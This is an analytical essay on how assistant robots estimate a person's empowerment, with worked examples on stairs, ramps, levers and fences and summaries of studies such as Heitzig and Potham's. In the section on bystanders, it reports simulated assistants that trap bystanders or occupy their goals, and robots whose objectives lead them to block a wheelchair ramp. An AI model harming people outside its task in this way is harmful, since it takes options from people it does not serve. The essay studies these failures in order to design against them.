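| 50% | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
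| 90% | 2.8 bits | 2 bits | 2.9 bits | 0.1 bits |

People can be wrong about their own abilities, especially those they haven't used for years. If the owner's answer is wrong 10% of the time, asking is worth 0.4 bits in the middle row and nothing in the other two.

Heitzig and Potham study a similar trade-off, in which a robot decides how many times to ask a person to confirm an order. In their example, the person makes a mistake 10% of the time and each step of delay lowers the value of a goal by 1%. Asking once is best, because it raises the person's capability to attain the goal from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time would lower it slightly. A robot that maximised capacity would have no reason to ask for confirmation.

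A robot can also assess the person. *PARAssist* (2026), a framework for personalised robot assistance, applies 15 criteria from standard scales of physical and cognitive capacity. In its home tests, the robot assesses the user from an image, which may not show limits such as a weak grip.

Some evidence suggests that preparing a robot for several bodies at once makes it more reliable. In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026) trained a robot in simulation to help a person rise from a chair. They varied the person's strength by scaling the limits on the turning force of each joint. One version of the robot learned from examples with people at full strength, another from people at a quarter of that strength, and a third from a mixture. Each version learned from the same number of examples and then helped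 people at four levels of strength, two of which were new to all three versions.

The version with mixed training succeeded in 95.7% of cases, compared with 94.0% for the version trained on weak people and 90.3% for the one trained on strong people. The gap between the first two is smaller than the variation between groups of test cases, so only the comparison with the version trained on strong people gives much support to mixed training. Assuming weakness worked better than assuming strength, but Ban and colleagues counted a case as a success if the person ended up standing, so the robot was not penalized for doing more of the lifting than necessary. None of the versions estimated empowerment.

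### When the assistant's ignorance looks like the person's weakness

A designer might save time by averaging the action-effect models and then computing empowerment once, rather than separately for every hypothesis, but this can give a very different result.

Suppose a person can pull one of two levers, one that opens the kitchen door and one that opens the bedroom door. The person knows which is which, but the assistant doesn't, and gives each arrangement a probability of one half. Under either arrangement the person can choose which door to open, which is 1 bit of empowerment, so the average of the two estimates is also 1 bit. If the assistant instead averages the two arrangements into a single model and then estimates empowerment, each lever in that model opens each door half the time. The choice of lever then has no effect on which door is likely to open, so the estimate is 0 bits.

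Averaging the models first can lower the estimate but never raise it. If w_i is the probability of hypothesis i, P_i is its action-effect model and C is capacity, then

C(Σ w_i P_i) ≤ Σ w_i C(P_i)

The gap is as large as possible in the lever example. An assistant that used the averaged model would register no loss if it removed both levers.

The effect on the ramp and the stairs is milder. With q at 0.5, the averaged model describes an owner whose attempts to get upstairs fail half the time, leaving them at the bottom, whereas the real owner either always succeeds or always fails. Clearing the stairs is worth 1.79 bits in the averaged model instead of 2, and the stairs score higher than the ramp only when q is above 0.61. This apparent caution comes from mistaking uncertainty about a fixed ability for a random chance of failure on each attempt.

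Salge and Polani accept that a model's own uncertainty "devalues" an agent's options. That is reasonable when an agent estimates its own empowerment, since an agent that doesn't know which lever opens which door can't choose a door. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) describes a calculation of this kind, in which the agent predicts the results of its actions from its own past experience. When an assistant estimates a person's empowerment, the relevant experience is the person's, but the assistant has only its own to predict from.

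Salge and Polani also expect an agent that is still learning to avoid complicated new situations and other agents at first. For the same reason, an assistant that averaged its models might steer a person away from the devices it understood least, even if the person knew them well.

An estimate of 0 bits is more defensible for someone who has never used the levers. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of an agent's actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent believes its actions have. A visitor who pulls a lever at random has 1 bit of objective empowerment and 0 bits of subjective. The averaged model gives the correct subjective figure for a visitor who knows no more than the assistant does, but the wrong one for the resident.

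Wilson and colleagues show how learning closes this gap in a simulated maze with cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Before it sees the cue, left and right have the same predicted results and count as one option, so the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. Afterwards, all three actions have different predicted results, so it has 1.58 bits. If it goes left or right without looking, it is stuck there with 0 bits. The researchers would prefer to measure "true empowerment", which is what an agent can actually do given its mistaken beliefs and its goals, but they have no working definition of it.

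### People the assistant does not serve

An assistant can question and observe its user, but it usually knows much less about visitors, neighbours and passers-by. Its work can affect them too.

In the grid experiments of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, bystanders lost empowerment, measured over a three-step horizon, in 27% to 96% of layouts. Assistants that inferred the user's goal were worse for bystanders than assistants that maximised the user's empowerment in all four sets of layouts, but the difference was statistically significant only in the two sets where the assistant could move boxes from a distance.

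Yang and colleagues looked at individual layouts to see how the losses happened. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the session. Another arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stayed in it until the user came that way. Neither assistant had any information about the bystander's goal.

The percentages don't show how often this would happen in an ordinary home, because the program that generated the small grids placed boxes around the user at the start. They also depend on the comparison with a random assistant. If a box traps a bystander in a corner, a random assistant will sometimes move it by accident, so an assistant that leaves the box alone counts as causing a loss.

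The assumption that bystanders move at random was false, because the simulated bystanders took the shortest route to their goals. If Yang and colleagues are right about its effect, this assumption kept the assistant from freezing the bystanders, but only by accident, because the assistant's objective gave no value to their options.

The assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment gave the bystander's empowerment the same weight as the user's. Bystanders then reached their goals more often and users less often. The researchers point out that there is no correct answer to how much weight each person should get, and the method still needs a list of each bystander's possible actions.

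A worst-case rule needs less information about each person. Suppose a delivery robot has to leave a trolley on either the steps or the ramp outside a library. Everyone who can climb the steps can also use the ramp, but one passer-by in 100 uses a wheelchair and can only use the ramp. Being able to choose whether to go in counts as 1 bit of empowerment. Leaving the trolley on the steps takes no empowerment from any passer-by, while leaving it on the ramp takes the full bit from a wheelchair user, an average loss of 0.01 bits per passer-by. If leaving it on the ramp gives the robot's own user an extra 0.02 bits, a robot that adds the user's and the passer-by's expected empowerment will block the ramp. A robot that uses the worst case for the passer-by will keep the ramp clear, and it needs only the information that some people use wheelchairs, not whether this person does.

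Heitzig and Potham's rule for combining several people's power gives extra protection to those who have least. In its simplest version, it adds up 2^(−bits) for everyone, and a lower total is better. If the user and the passer-by have 1 bit each, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Taking away the passer-by's only bit raises the passer-by's term to 1, and no gain for the user can bring the total back down to 1.

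This protection weakens when the robot doesn't know who would lose the bit. If there is a 1% chance that the passer-by uses a wheelchair, blocking the ramp raises their expected part only from 0.5 to 0.505. It also gives the robot's user an extra 0.02 bits, which lowers the user's part to 0.493. The total falls to 0.998, so the robot blocks the ramp.

### Abilities that change

Even an accurate description of a person's body goes out of date. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) recommends that future robots adjust their help to a person's strength, stiffness and fatigue, and update which postures the person can reach comfortably as the person tires. No published experiment appears to have tested an assistant that estimates empowerment while a person recovers, learns a skill or gets new equipment, but some likely problems follow from the mathematics.

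Suppose an owner can climb stairs in the morning but not in the evening. A robot that knows only that the owner can climb them half the time expects 2 bits of empowerment from clearing either the stairs or the ramp. If the robot has time to clear one route each morning and one each evening, it can average 2.5 bits by clearing the stairs in the morning and the ramp in the evening. Keeping track of the time of day therefore adds 0.5 bits, as much as asking did at q = 0.5.

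Recovery is harder to track because the assistant may have stopped looking for it. After an owner with a broken hip fails to climb the stairs, the robot correctly sets q to 0. If its model assumes that physical abilities never change, q stays at 0 and the robot never has a reason to ask again. If the model allows a 5% chance each week that the ability has returned, q reaches 0.23 after five weeks and passes 0.5 after 14. If the time and annoyance of a question are as bad for the owner as losing 0.2 bits, the robot should ask again after five weeks.

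Some choices are permanent, so the robot can't correct them after it learns more about what a person can do. Suppose the owner has 1 bit of empowerment while unable to climb, and would have 3 bits once they could use the stairs. The robot is considering removing the staircase to make room for a cupboard. If it assumes that the owner will never climb, it estimates no loss, even if its model of what they can do today is exact. If the owner recovers in 60 days, they will have 2 bits less on every day after that than if the staircase had stayed. Even if the robot gives each day 1% less weight than the day before, these losses add up to about 109 bits.

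Salge and Polani describe simulations in which agents moved blocks to increase their own empowerment, and the structures they built reflected their particular bodies. An assistant that rearranged a house to increase a person's empowerment would gradually fit it to the body it assumes the person has. The closer the fit, the more the assistant might have to undo when the person's abilities changed.

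Help can also prevent an ability from returning. Suppose a robot can carry its owner upstairs whenever they ask, which gives them 3 bits immediately, or help them practise climbing, which leaves them with 1 bit for a month and 3 bits after that. Adding up the monthly bits over a year, being carried gives 36 and practising gives 34, so the robot carries them. But if the robot has a 2% chance each month of breaking down for good, the expected total for being carried drops to 33.5, so practising is better.

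Heitzig and Potham suggest building in an assumption of this kind, so that the robot plans as if there were a small chance that it will start to act at random, or even against people's power. They expect this to make people less dependent on the robot. In the example, the assumption works only if the robot's model also includes how practice affects the owner's legs.

New equipment can suddenly change what a person can do. If someone can't climb stairs and boxes block the staircase, installing a stairlift or moving the boxes won't help on its own, but doing both could let them reach the whole upper floor. A robot that judged each step by its immediate effect would take neither. To recognise the benefit, it has to look far enough ahead to cover both steps and treat the person's equipment as something that can change.

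### Whose knowledge the estimate should use

A person can be limited by what they don't know, as well as by their strength or equipment. For example, they may not know that a door is open or that a drop is dangerous. People who favour empowerment as a goal for AI disagree about whether an assistant should include such limits when it estimates a person's empowerment.

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a forum essay, starts from the idea that people with very different values would all like more health, wealth and future options. A related argument from forum discussion is that modeling people's irrationality is generally a mistake. For example, a child who doesn't understand that a fence is there to stop them falling down the stairs thinks it only takes away somewhere to go. On this view, an AI should compute the child's empowerment with its own, better model of the world, in which the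 fence prevents death or disability.

The conclusion about the fence seems right, but the assistant needs more than a better understanding of stairs to reach it. Capacity is calculated as if the child made the best possible use of every action, and a child who used the stairs that well wouldn't fall. Suppose the child can reach two upstairs rooms and, without the fence, the hall below. An assistant that assumes perfect use estimates the child's empowerment at 1.58 bits without the fence and 1 bit with it, so it takes the fence down.

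The fence becomes worthwhile once the assistant predicts that this child may fall. If the chance of a fall is 1% a day and a fall would leave the child with 0 bits, the daily estimates over a year add up to about 154 bits without the fence and 365 bits with it. The assistant should therefore use its own knowledge to predict what a fall would do, and it also needs a realistic model of how the child behaves.

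Heitzig and Potham deliberately include such limits. They expect their robot to give people the means to harm themselves only if it believes they most probably won't. But a robot that underrates an adult's judgement will withhold options that the adult could have used safely.

The argument about the child concerns knowledge, so it doesn't justify ignoring the limits of a person's body. A better model of the world would account for the wheelchair user's physical limits and predict that the person can't climb the stairs. An assistant can often tell the person what it knows, or use that knowledge for their benefit, but it can't give them its own ability to climb.

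The difference affects which kind of help works. Suppose a side door is closed but unlocked, and two people never use it. One thinks it is locked, and the other isn't strong enough to push it open. If each person's only other option is to stay where they are, the estimates are as follows.

| Why the person doesn't use the door | Estimate using the person's knowledge | Estimate using the assistant's knowledge | Estimate if the assistant holds the door open |
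|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks it is locked | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Can't push it | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

An assistant that computed only the first estimate couldn't tell these people apart. One that computed only the second would conclude that the person who wrongly believes the door is locked needs no help. The difference between the two estimates is how much each person would gain from being told whether the door is locked, which is 1 bit for the person with the false belief and nothing for the other.

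*MindHelper* (2026) describes a robot that responds to a person's false belief only when it gets in the way of what the person is doing. In one example, a man can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, so the robot takes it out of the refrigerator and gives it to him. If he could get to the refrigerator himself, telling him where the apple was would have been enough. Handing it to him would also work if he couldn't, and the test scenarios do include wheelchair users and children.

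Some limits involve both knowledge and the body. A person with dementia may forget what the assistant tells them, and someone who understands how to use crutches may still need weeks of practice. The assistant has to estimate how long the person will remember an explanation, or how quickly they will improve with practice.

### The same help for different people

The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about human welfare. People differ in what they can do with the same resources, so comparing their incomes or possessions doesn't show what opportunities they have. His capability approach, which inspired Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, compares those opportunities instead. A cleared staircase, for example, is a resource that can add 2 bits of empowerment for someone who can climb it but none for someone who can't.

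Heitzig and Potham argue that their robot will generally divide a resource equally between two people. They assume that both people turn the resource into power at the same rate. Suppose instead that a robot has six hours to spend on two people. Each hour adds 1 bit to the first person's power but only half a bit to the power of the second, who moves more slowly. Both start with 0 bits.

| How the robot divides its time | First person | Second person |
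|---|---|---|
| Largest total number of bits | 6 hours, 6 bits | 0 hours, 0 bits |
| Equal hours | 3 hours, 3 bits | 3 hours, 1.5 bits |
| Heitzig and Potham's rule, simplest version | 2.67 hours, 2.67 bits | 3.33 hours, 1.67 bits |
| Equal bits | 2 hours, 2 bits | 4 hours, 2 bits |

A robot that maximised total empowerment would give all its time to the person who needed it less. Under Heitzig and Potham's rule, the slower person gets more of the robot's time but still ends up with less power. If the robot wrongly assumed that both people gained 1 bit an hour, it would divide its time equally under the same rule and estimate that each person had 3 bits, when the slower person had only 1.5.
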